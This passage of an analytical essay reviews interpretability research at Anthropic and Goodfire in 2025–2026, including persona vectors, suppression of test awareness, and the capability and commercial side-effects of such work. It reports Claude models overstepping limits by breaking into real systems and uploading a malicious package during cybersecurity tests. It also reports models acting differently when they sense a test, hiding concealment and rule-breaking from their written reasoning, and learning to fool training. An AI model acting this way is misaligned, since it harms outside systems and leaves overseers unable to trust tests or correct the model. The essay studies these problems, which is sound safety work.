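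The exercise detected a problem but didn't change any product. It also can't show how much interpretability added, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. Searching the data worked well in this case because some documents openly described the errors. The training data might contain no such documents for an aim that arose by accident. Anthropic would need to compare a team that had only the weights with one that had only the data to separate the two advantages.

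An audit of this kind takes skilled people a lot of time. In July 2025 Anthropic published a note on having AI agents do the auditing, using interpretability tools among others. Anthropic later assessed Claude in a similar way.

### Persona vectors

That summer, researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and elsewhere published *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes ways to change a model as well as inspect it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Chen and colleagues concentrated on malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), and experimented on two small open models rather than Claude.

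The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. An AI model uses the description to write instructions that call for the trait, instructions that call for its opposite, and questions on which the difference should show. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of instructions, and the researchers average its activity in each case. The vector is the difference:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

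With only two numbers in each list, the average might be (3, 1) for sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for frank ones. The vector is then (2, 0), and the second number plays no part in the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the researchers repeat this at different layers and keep the vector with the strongest steering effect. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the vector to its activity at every token it generates:

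$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

Persona vectors help explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave less ethically in almost every way. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes evidence that training can reduce errors faster by moving the model along a persona vector than by teaching it the narrow behaviour alone. Moving the model along the vector affects its conduct in nearly every context. Two research groups confirmed the vectors' role by steering models. They produced misalignment by adding activity along such a vector and suppressed it by subtracting that activity.

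A developer can also use a persona vector to check training data before using it. For each example, the developer compares the model's activity on the answer in the data with its activity on the answer it would have given by itself:

$$\Delta P = \left(h_{\text{data}} - h_{\text{own}}\right)\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Suppose the activity is (4, 7) for the answer in the data and (1, 2) for the model's own answer. With the sycophancy vector (2, 0), ΔP is 3, so training on the example would probably make the model more sycophantic. The large difference in the second number doesn't count. The textbook notes that this check catches examples that filters built from language models miss. For instance, Chen and colleagues found that answers to vague questions could encourage hallucination, although a person reading them might see nothing wrong.

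In the last technique, steering during training, researchers strengthen the unwanted trait while the model trains and remove the steering afterwards. Suppose a model's activity would have to move three units along the sycophancy vector to fit some flawed data. Training would normally change the weights to produce that movement. If the researchers add the three units themselves, the weights don't need to change in that way, and once the steering stops, the model is about as frank as it was before training.

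Chen and colleagues measured the effect on general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. Suppressing a trait after training could lower the model's score, whereas steering during training lowered it little or not at all. The result shows that a developer may be able to prevent an unwanted trait with almost no loss of general ability, but it doesn't show a gain in capabilities. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so it might not detect worse performance on long tasks such as programming.

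The data check is more likely to help capabilities. A developer who removes examples that encourage hallucination gets a more accurate model. The method also isn't limited to dangerous traits. Later researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality traits, and showed that they could combine the vectors. A company could use the same technique to give its product whatever personality customers prefer.

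### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used interpretability on Claude more visibly in September 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The white-box section of the model's system card is about 26 pages long. Researchers compared the model's internal activity at different points in training, then suppressed the activity connected with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

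Amodei later cited this experiment. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes one of its scenarios, a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The emails activated features for artificial or test-like situations. When researchers suppressed those features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic also found that the model's internal recognition of tests had become more salient during training.

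Suppression showed that recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, which a probe alone couldn't have shown. It also gave Anthropic a rough idea of how far to trust its other tests. Behavioural testing can't easily provide this, because the problem is how the model responds to being tested. Suppression was an experiment to detect a problem, and Anthropic didn't apply it to the model customers received.

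The comparison of training stages could have led to a change in later models, because a developer who knows when a feature grew can look for the training data responsible and remove it. That would fix a safety problem with no obvious benefit to customers, since a model that recognises tests less readily isn't any better at its work.

### Looking inside Mythos during misbehaviour

For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic examined what was active inside the model while it was breaking rules. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the system card, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They then used gradients to estimate which features mattered to its behaviour. If $z_i$ is the strength of feature i and y is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular action, the feature's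 contribution is roughly

$$z_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}$$

A very active feature can still have an estimated contribution near zero if small changes in it wouldn't affect the action. Researchers can use this estimate instead of switching off features one at a time, but it can be wrong when a large change has a different effect from a small one.

The features they found had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4a*, from the same unofficial summary, reports that features for concealment and rule violation were regularly active when the model did something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of it. The model also sometimes considered, without writing it down, how a grader would score its work. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, it privately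 considered that it might be in a test.

These findings can help distinguish a mistake from knowing misconduct. But feature labels can mislead because they describe the text that activates a feature. A model doing legitimate security work has to represent the idea of bypassing security, and a guilt feature may be active because the model recognises that people would disapprove. Neither activation proves that the model is scheming, and an active guilt feature doesn't prove that the model feels guilty.

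Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools, which let a model act on its own. The interpretability team took part in the testing. The white-box methods soon became routine, and Anthropic used them again for the Claude Opus 4.7 system card.

In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware the actions were transgressive. Anthropic still released the model after judging its behaviour roughly comparable to that of another recent Claude model. The finding may have helped staff decide how closely to monitor the model, but it reduced risk only to the extent that they acted on it.

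### Investigating the cybersecurity incidents

The four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests were a harder problem for interpretability. In the most serious, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet it had reached as a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted this explanation, but in September 2026 it published a longer investigation and said it was no longer confident about what the model had believed.

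Investigators used two interpretability tools. One was the natural language autoencoder, which turns internal activity into a written description. The other, the template lens, measures how closely the activity resembles the average activity just before a given word, such as "perhaps". Each tool found some signs of doubt that the model hadn't expressed:

| What investigators looked for in Mythos 5 | Result |
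|---|---|
| Words of uncertainty where the reasoning called the environment simulated (template lens) | 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched comparison |
| A signal that the environment was real, in actions where the reasoning called it simulated (autoencoder) | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |
| A stable signal of rationalisation when the model told questioners that its actions were harmless (autoencoder) | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) |

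Anthropic said this evidence was inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The descriptions can contain invented details, and they may simply describe the text. If a model is writing an argument that its surroundings are simulated before carrying on, "building a justification for continuing" accurately describes the text even if the model is sincere.

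Investigators tried to rule this out with a second model, an internal one that had also broken into an outside system. In 210 answers, it said it would stop if the target were real but then continued with its task. Ten of these showed a stable signal of rationalisation, and investigators found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But a signal that appears in only 4.8% of answers is easy to miss in a small sample. If the comparison group had contained 15 answers, for example, a signal just as common would have been absent from all of them almost half the time:

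$$\left(1 - \tfrac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 0.48$$

Experiments that needed no interpretability produced clearer results. When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, investigators reran the model from an important decision with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It always abandoned the original route only when a message stated unambiguously that the system was live.

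Together, these experiments are good evidence that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task. The interpretability results are consistent with that conclusion but add little support for it. Anthropic's investigators said they trusted the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers most, since researchers have more experience interpreting them.

The remedy also came from outside interpretability. Anthropic had left some alignment exercises out of the final training of Mythos 5. In one kind, the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting this. Anthropic had trained one version with the exercises and one without, and chose the one without because employees found it much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave an intermediate version of the model a wider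 range of such exercises. Researchers graded what the models wrote and did for how biased their reasoning was, on a scale from 1 to 10. The intermediate version's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

### What the latest scores measure

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one model with different safeguards. By then, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the main behavioural audit, and an AI judge scored the investigator's findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the system card, describes the scoring. A score of 1 means no sign of evaluation awareness, and a score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect that awareness to a concrete choice.

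Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models. The 29% for Mythos Preview isn't comparable because it is the share of transcripts in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

The critic's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell from the audit's score how often the model would misbehave without awareness. Suppose Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 1% of the audit's transcripts, a figure invented for this example. If awareness had prevented misbehaviour in all of the 43% of transcripts where it shaped a choice, the rate without awareness would be 44%. If it had prevented none, the rate would still be 1%.

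A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In Anthropic's simulated reconstruction of the cybersecurity incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. Such a model might behave better in the real world than in the test. Interpretability is well suited to measuring this effect. Researchers have already suppressed this awareness in Sonnet 4.5 and measured what changed, and a similar experiment here would estimate how much the awareness affected the models' behaviour.

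### Has interpretability remained an independent test?

Amodei's 2025 essay asked developers to keep interpretability mostly out of training, so that a clean scan would still mean something. The practices above differ in how closely they follow that rule:

| Use of interpretability | Do the readings shape the model? | Does the reading still work as a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing exercise | No | Yes |
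| Flagging data with a persona vector | Yes, through the choice of data | Partly |
| Steering with a persona vector during training | Yes, directly | Not by itself, for that trait |
| Suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 | No, only in experiments | Yes |
| White-box scores for new models | Only if staff change training in response | Yes, but less after each response |
| Investigating the incidents | No direct effect reported | Yes |

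Using a test to flag training data passes much more information from the test to the model than using it to decide on release. A decision to release or withhold a model carries at most one bit, while a choice of which 1,000 examples to drop from 100,000 can carry about 8,000 bits. Most of those bits would concern the examples themselves, and training wouldn't reward the model for producing a clean reading, so the danger is smaller than with direct training against a detector. Still, a low sycophancy reading would be weaker evidence if the developer had already used the same vector to select the data.

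Steering during training makes the problem more obvious. It is meant to stop training from moving the model along a particular vector, so measuring the model along that vector afterwards mostly checks whether the technique worked as designed. The trait could survive in some other form. Developers therefore need a check that wasn't used to make the model, such as a behavioural test or a new vector extracted from the finished model with different questions.

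Anthropic's published uses of interpretability on Claude are mostly consistent with the rule. The clearest departures are the persona vector experiments, which used other companies' open models. Anthropic's practice in its main training runs is less certain. Neither its September investigation nor *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, states whether the company trains production models on interpretability signals. The startup Goodfire openly does this kind of training.

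The August account shows that Anthropic worries about the same danger with other tests. The company tries hard not to train on a model's written reasoning, because doing so might teach the model to hide its thinking. It also adapted a monitor for some of its training environments so that models wouldn't have an incentive to evade it. In February 2026, when researchers saw Mythos Preview learning to fool its training process, they discarded three days of training and fixed the tasks before resuming. That response is close to Amodei's preferred use of a test, since Anthropic threw away the affected version rather than training it until it passed.

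But the company also found that software errors had caused it to train on written reasoning by accident in a fraction of its runs. Interpretability readings could leak into training in the same way once they are part of everyday development. If one automated system scores transcripts with interpretability tools and another uses those scores to select training tasks, the readings will affect training without anyone deciding to break the rule. Anthropic has since added technical protections against accidental training on written reasoning. A similar barrier for interpretability readings would be more reliable than a policy of being "very hesitant".

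### Does making Claude more reliable count as spillover?

A safety fix counts as capability spillover if it also makes Claude perform tasks better. Detecting a problem without fixing it usually doesn't count. Anthropic learned about its models from the auditing exercise and from suppressing test awareness, but neither made the models more capable. Removing training examples that encourage hallucination does count as spillover. A fix for recklessness is harder to classify. A model that stops when a task is impossible has no new skills, but people can leave it to work alone more often.

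Such gains are arguably harmless. Customers already press every developer for reliability, so most of these improvements would come without interpretability. The persona vector results suggest that prevention has little effect on general ability. Some safety measures also slow a company down. Anthropic discarded three days of training and, in April, froze changes to its production training environments for about a month while it repaired them. Neither delay came from an interpretability result, but a better detector would presumably cause more of them.

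More reliable models help safety research as well as capabilities research, because both kinds of researcher waste less time when Claude invents fewer results. Some of the dangerous behaviour in the incidents came from a model trying to finish a task by any means, so a fix may also remove a kind of persistence that customers partly liked. Employees preferred the version of Mythos 5 without the extra alignment exercises, but this is now weaker evidence of a trade-off, because Anthropic no longer thinks the exercises were particularly responsible for making the model lazy. If safety and usability don't conflict in that case, more alignment training may improve the product.

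The case against starts from the way errors accumulate. If a model makes a fatal error with probability e at each step, its chance of completing a task of n steps is

$$(1-e)^n$$

If any error fails the task, a model with a 1% error rate per step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises that to about 61%, and doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time, from about 69 steps to 138. Real models can often correct their errors, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows why a modest gain in reliability can matter so much to an agent. A fix that seems only to improve a model's manners in a short conversation could noticeably increase the amount of work the model can do unsupervised.

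Some of that work is AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that AI speeds up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3 (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A fix that makes Claude a better research assistant therefore helps to build the next Claude. This effect is private, so competitors can't copy it, but it can compound as each model helps to build the next.

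Suppose, purely for illustration, that fixes based on interpretability raised the factor from 1.90 to 1.92, and that dangerous capabilities would otherwise arrive in 24 months. If all progress depended on this factor, they would arrive sooner by

$$24\left(1-\frac{1.90}{1.92}\right) = 0.25 \text{ months}$$

or about a week. Progress also depends on computing power, so the true effect of such a change would be smaller. To get a c of several months by this route, interpretability would have to account for a large share of the value of AI assistance, and nothing in the public record suggests that it does.

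Interpretability can also help a product through safeguards, without making the model itself more skilled. When Anthropic checked whether the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests would have stopped the incidents, it used scores from a "probe classifier", apparently one that reads the model's internal activity. More than 40% of the model's turns in each of the three main incidents triggered it, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that strong safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. If probes make those safeguards accurate enough, they also let Anthropic sell a more capable model more widely. That is good for customers and reduces misuse, but it counts toward c as well as s.

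The published figures don't directly measure the size of any of these effects. They count signals of deception, test awareness and biased reasoning, and none compares a Claude trained with help from interpretability with one trained without it. The incident investigation is the most detailed public account of how Anthropic traces and fixes a fault, and in that case Anthropic fixed it by changing the training tasks. That is mild evidence that interpretability has so far contributed little to Claude's reliability. The safety benefits from these uses may therefore be small too, because tools that haven't yet changed the model much have had little chance to make it safer.

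## Interpretability as a selling point, 2025–2026

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei hoped interpretability would win Anthropic customers who need to know why a model made a decision. The clearest commercial uses since then have been less direct. Anthropic apparently uses signals from inside its models to help block misuse, and Goodfire, a startup it backed, sells interpretability tools for designing and training models. Goodfire's work is also the clearest example so far of interpretability being used to improve models.

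### Explanations, filters and steering

Amodei's example of such a customer was a mortgage lender. A lender with thousands of applications would need explanations that are right nearly every time and hold up when an applicant disputes one. Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details. An investigator can check a few descriptions against other evidence, but a lender couldn't check them all. Explanations of individual decisions are therefore probably the hardest form of interpretability to sell.

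A misuse filter only has to recognise that a conversation is probably dangerous, not explain why. A probe can do this with little extra compute because it reads activity the model has already produced. An episode in June 2026 showed how much revenue can depend on such filters. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, when the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026), an article in Thompson's business newsletter Stratechery, quotes the company's account. Anthropic said it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to comply, and that the government seemed to be reacting to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the weaknesses exposed by the bypass were minor, but doubts about a filter had still taken its best models off the market for a time. If probes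 make the filters harder to bypass, interpretability is worth a lot to Anthropic even if customers never see it at work.

Steering has been a product for longer. Golden Gate Claude was only a demonstration, but by 2025 Goodfire was offering customers Ember, a platform that gave them "direct, programmable access" to a model's internal activity so they could adjust its behaviour themselves.

Customers may also choose Claude simply because Anthropic seems careful. Its website adds to that impression by saying it works to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". But in November 2026 the site's short descriptions of its three newest models covered coding, finance, science, office work, speed and price, and none mentioned interpretability. Opus 5.5, for instance, cost 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work. Two-line descriptions leave out a great deal, but these give some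 idea of what Anthropic expects most buyers to care about.

Sales of Claude put pressure on competitors to do the research Amodei wanted from them only if customers are buying the interpretability tools, rather than Anthropic's reputation. If a bank picks Claude because a probe can detect when a loan decision relied on the applicant's race, a rival would have to learn to interpret its own models to match it. But if the bank is choosing Claude because Anthropic publishes impressive research, the rival could compete by publicising its own safety work.

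### Anthropic's investment in Goodfire

Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, the month Amodei published his essay. Menlo Ventures led the round and Anthropic took part. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, and described this as a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly. He gave no commercial reason, but Goodfire's own pitch was broader. It told customers that Ember could help them discover the knowledge in a model, shape its behaviour and improve its performance.

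Anthropic's stake in Goodfire was apparently small. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* puts it at $1 million and says the money came through the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund that Anthropic launched with Menlo. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* says instead that the fund had backed Goodfire earlier and that this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Menlo was in a better position to know, but only AIM Research gives an amount. If $1 million is right, Anthropic supplied 2% of the round, and Goodfire could probably have raised the money without it. Amodei's endorsement may have been more valuable to Goodfire than the investment.

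Goodfire announced another $150 million in funding on 5 February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Anthropic isn't among the investors named in Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, though the list ends with "others". By then Goodfire was working with Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. Part of its business was scientific discovery. It had found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model built by the company Prima Mente.

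The other part was "intentional design", using interpretability to decide what a model learns. Goodfire complained that developers feed data to a model and watch the metrics, mostly without knowing why anything changes. It was now selling the deliberate design that Olah had hoped for in 2019, and was looking for a few partners who wanted custom frontier models.

### Training a model with its own internal signals

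In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training favours the attempts that earn the highest reward. This works best when a computer can check the result, as with mathematics or code. It is expensive for long factual answers, because a person or program must look up each claim. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire tested whether a model's internal activity could provide the reward instead.

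The researchers used Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, biology and history. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to judge which were hallucinations. The researchers trained one probe on Gemma's activity to locate factual claims and another to estimate the probability that each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the system prompted Gemma, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained to imitate Gemini's grades, then judged the retractions and corrections.

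The reward was a product of three scores:

$$R = L \times S \times P$$

Here L measures whether the response is legible, S measures whether it is substantive and on topic, and P is the probe's estimate of the probability that the response has dealt with the error. Because the scores are multiplied, good writing can't make up for a false correction. A response with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets only 0.16 overall.

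With the probes still running after training, the system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model and did about as well on standard benchmarks. For each suspicious claim, the model wrote 32 possible responses and a probe chose the best. The reduction had three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations avoided or resolved, per 100 originally |
|---|---|
| The trained model invents less to begin with | 10 |
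| Corrections placed in the answer prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve errors already made | 13 |

In its funding announcement, Goodfire said that it had used interpretability in reinforcement learning to cut a model's hallucinations by half. That is true of the whole system, but a customer who used the trained model without the probes would get only 10 points of that reduction. Training also improved the corrections, so it contributed more than those 10 points. The same monitoring, with corrections placed in the answers, cut the untrained model's hallucinations by roughly 31%.

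The cost matters more for the pace of AI. Scoring a correction with a probe was about 90 times cheaper than having Gemini grade it, and the cost of a reliable reward limits which skills developers can train. If a model's internal activity also indicates whether a legal argument is sound or a research plan is sensible, developers could use similar probes to train those skills cheaply. Prasad and colleagues hope that features will help people design models with "desirable capabilities". So far they have shown this for one behaviour in one fairly small model, and the method works only if the model already has a usable internal signal of how well it is doing. Still, this is a more direct route from interpretability to capabilities than induction heads were, because the probe's scores are used to train the model.

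It is also the kind of training Amodei warned about in his essay. As a precaution, Prasad and colleagues have the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text, rather than the model being trained. The model being trained therefore can't earn a higher reward by changing its internal activity, but it can still learn to write text that the probe wrongly approves of. A developer can catch this for hallucinations by checking the facts, but would have no comparable check if the model were rewarded this way for seeming honest about its aims.

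Goodfire has also used interpretability to debug training data before a training run. Ai2, a research institute that publishes the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, described one such project in September 2026. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, had made Olmo more capable but more willing to help with harmful requests, such as ones presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to examples in which the preferred answer complied with the request and the rejected answer discouraged it. The researchers then tested changes to the data meant to restore the safeguard while keeping the gains in ability.

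The method also predicted that training would make Olmo more willing to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. This change is harmless, but nobody would have thought to test for it. Auditors need a way to find such changes, and this is good evidence that a company with commercial motives can develop one. It would also save developers money by letting them find such faults before paying for a full training run.

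### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion during talks in the summer of 2026. According to its article *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested during the talks in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had moved to Goodfire after working at OpenAI. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way.

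On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's terms for each. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to examine the models' internals, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

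Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and the stated terms support him. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing, whereas Goodfire will work mainly for the people whose models it examines. That could make Goodfire's findings more useful to OpenAI, because those people can stop a bad run or change the data, but less useful to outsiders who want an independent judgement. Debugging could also speed up capabilities, because a fault in a training run can harm a model's performance as well as its alignment.

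### How Anthropic presents safety to investors and the public

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its planned public share sale, treats safety on its opening pages as a matter of governance. Anthropic calls its legal structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust can elect most of the board. These arrangements contribute to a reputation for safety and may reassure investors, but they don't help a customer understand one of Claude's decisions.

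Outside commentators think Anthropic's business depends on speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic says it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Both views are interpretations, and neither is specifically about interpretability. But if Mowshowitz is right about the plan, a tool that helps Anthropic train better models will be easier to justify to shareholders than one that only reveals problems that could delay them.

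Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), written for the public, sets out five aims, the first being to solve the technical problems of AI safety. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, cites new protein designs, help for teams fighting an Ebola outbreak and more than 33,000 serious software flaws that Claude helped defenders find as examples of AI's present benefits. On the report's web page, she writes that building advanced AI safely isn't "a niche concern or a competitive differentiator".

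Dario Amodei, by contrast, had hoped that interpretability would give Anthropic a unique advantage. Her statement is about safety in general, as something every developer should practise, and his is about using one part of it to attract customers, so the two don't quite contradict each other. But they do conflict over time, because the report's second aim is for AI safety to become a universal practice, and the closer Anthropic gets to this, the less it can charge for being safer than everyone else. Interpretability could pay for itself while few developers offer it, then need other funding once it has spread.

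### Did the advantage make rivals invest?

Amodei's case for commercial interpretability is part of what he calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible development works and its competitors follow. In October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the company's conduct, Amodei replied that the forces behind this race are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). For interpretability, these forces would be profits that pay for research and lost sales that push other developers to do their own.

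The first has some support. Investors put $200 million into Goodfire in about ten months, a large sum for a small field, and they presumably expected a return. Some of the money paid for research that anyone can read. OpenAI's use of interpretability also grew, at least in that the company brought in Goodfire's researchers and platform.

There is much less evidence that Anthropic's commercial advantage caused that growth. The summer talks followed OpenAI's own security breaches, and the November arrangement had other causes as well. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive promised in September to admit outside evaluators because Anthropic had promised to do so. OpenAI attributed the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. So Anthropic probably influenced OpenAI by making a public promise that OpenAI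 felt it had to match, rather than by winning customers with a model it could explain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its strategy in 2025 because of disappointing research results, which had little to do with sales.

Amodei's mechanism would have stronger support if a large customer left a competitor because it couldn't explain its models, and that competitor then hired interpretability researchers, or if buyers started to require interpretability in their contracts. The events at OpenAI are better evidence that accidents and public commitments can spread the research.

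### What the revenue pays for

Revenue pays for computing power and wider deployment as well as research. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic planned to spend the money from its 2026 funding round on safety and interpretability research, more computing power, and its products and partnerships. In May its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Calvin criticized, among other things, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions made before he called for a slowdown.

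A small share of the revenue could still make a large difference to interpretability. Suppose better misuse filters bring Anthropic an extra $1 billion, and it spends 2% of this on interpretability and 60% on computing power. These percentages are made up. Interpretability would get $20 million, a tenth of what Goodfire raised in its two large rounds. The $600 million for computing power would be less than 0.1% of the roughly $800 billion in commitments that Mowshowitz counts. Relative to these totals, interpretability would gain over a hundred times as much as computing power.

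This supports Anthropic's side of the argument, but a 10% larger budget doesn't bring safety tools forward by 10%, and some of the $20 million might pay for findings that also improve capabilities. The result also depends on the company spending the 2%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces public reporting on how the company divides its computing power. If such reports list interpretability separately for several years, outsiders will be able to see whether interpretability keeps its share as revenue grows.

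Both the hopes and the fears about the commercial route depend on interpretability bringing in a lot of money. If it accounts for only a tiny part of Anthropic's sales, the revenue pays for few additional chips, but competitors also have little reason to copy it. The published evidence doesn't separate sales due to interpretability from sales due to Claude's programming ability, so it doesn't justify blaming interpretability for much of the company's spending on computing power or crediting it with making safety profitable.

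Commercial pressure can also change what interpretability researchers work on. In 2023 Anthropic argued that developers would invest more in alignment if it made their products more valuable. This incentive works well for faults that customers notice. A law firm, for example, will pay to stop a model from inventing court cases. But the firm wouldn't notice a hidden aim in a model that behaves perfectly there, so it has no reason to pay for a search. A company that followed demand would keep improving its hallucination probes and might never look for hidden aims.

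Goodfire's record only partly fits this worry. Its best-known training experiment was about hallucinations, but it also investigated Olmo's willingness to help with harmful requests, and in June 2026 it published work on detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested. Its arrangement with OpenAI includes monitoring training runs for alignment. AI developers can be customers for this kind of work even when law firms and banks aren't, because developers have to answer for a model that misbehaves. But OpenAI went to Goodfire only after its own AI had caused breaches that people noticed. A model that hid its aims until it could do serious harm would create no such demand beforehand.

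## Doubts about the benefit and Anthropic's change of priorities, 2025–2026

If few customers will pay for a search for hidden aims, AI developers have to fund it for the sake of safety, which makes sense only if the search can succeed. In 2025 several leading researchers concluded that the most ambitious version of this search probably couldn't succeed. Under the gap test, if the research brings safety tools forward by almost no time, even a tiny speed-up in dangerous capabilities makes it harmful. But the rough estimate for the induction heads paper, based on invented assumptions, put that speed-up at about three days. If most findings are like that one, a critic can argue that interpretability does more harm than good only by showing that it is nearly useless for safety.

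### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had helped to popularise the year before. In March 2025 the team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the classifier had not seen in training. The team compared two classifiers:

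$$\text{ordinary probe: } w\cdot h + b \qquad\qquad \text{sparse probe: } \sum_{i \in S} w_i z_i + b$$

The ordinary probe gives a fitted weight to every number in the model's raw activity $h$, while the sparse probe uses only a small set $S$ of the autoencoder's features $z$. The sparse probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected it to do better, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training examples. Autoencoders trained specifically on chat data closed about half of the gap, but the ordinary probe still did better and used much less compute.

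Nine months later, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues explained what they thought had gone wrong in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The DeepMind team had judged its autoencoders mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an autoencoder could be trusted, or how much a slightly smaller error helped. The researchers learned far more once they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. Besides performing worse than probes, the autoencoders did poorly at "unlearning", removing particular knowledge from a model.

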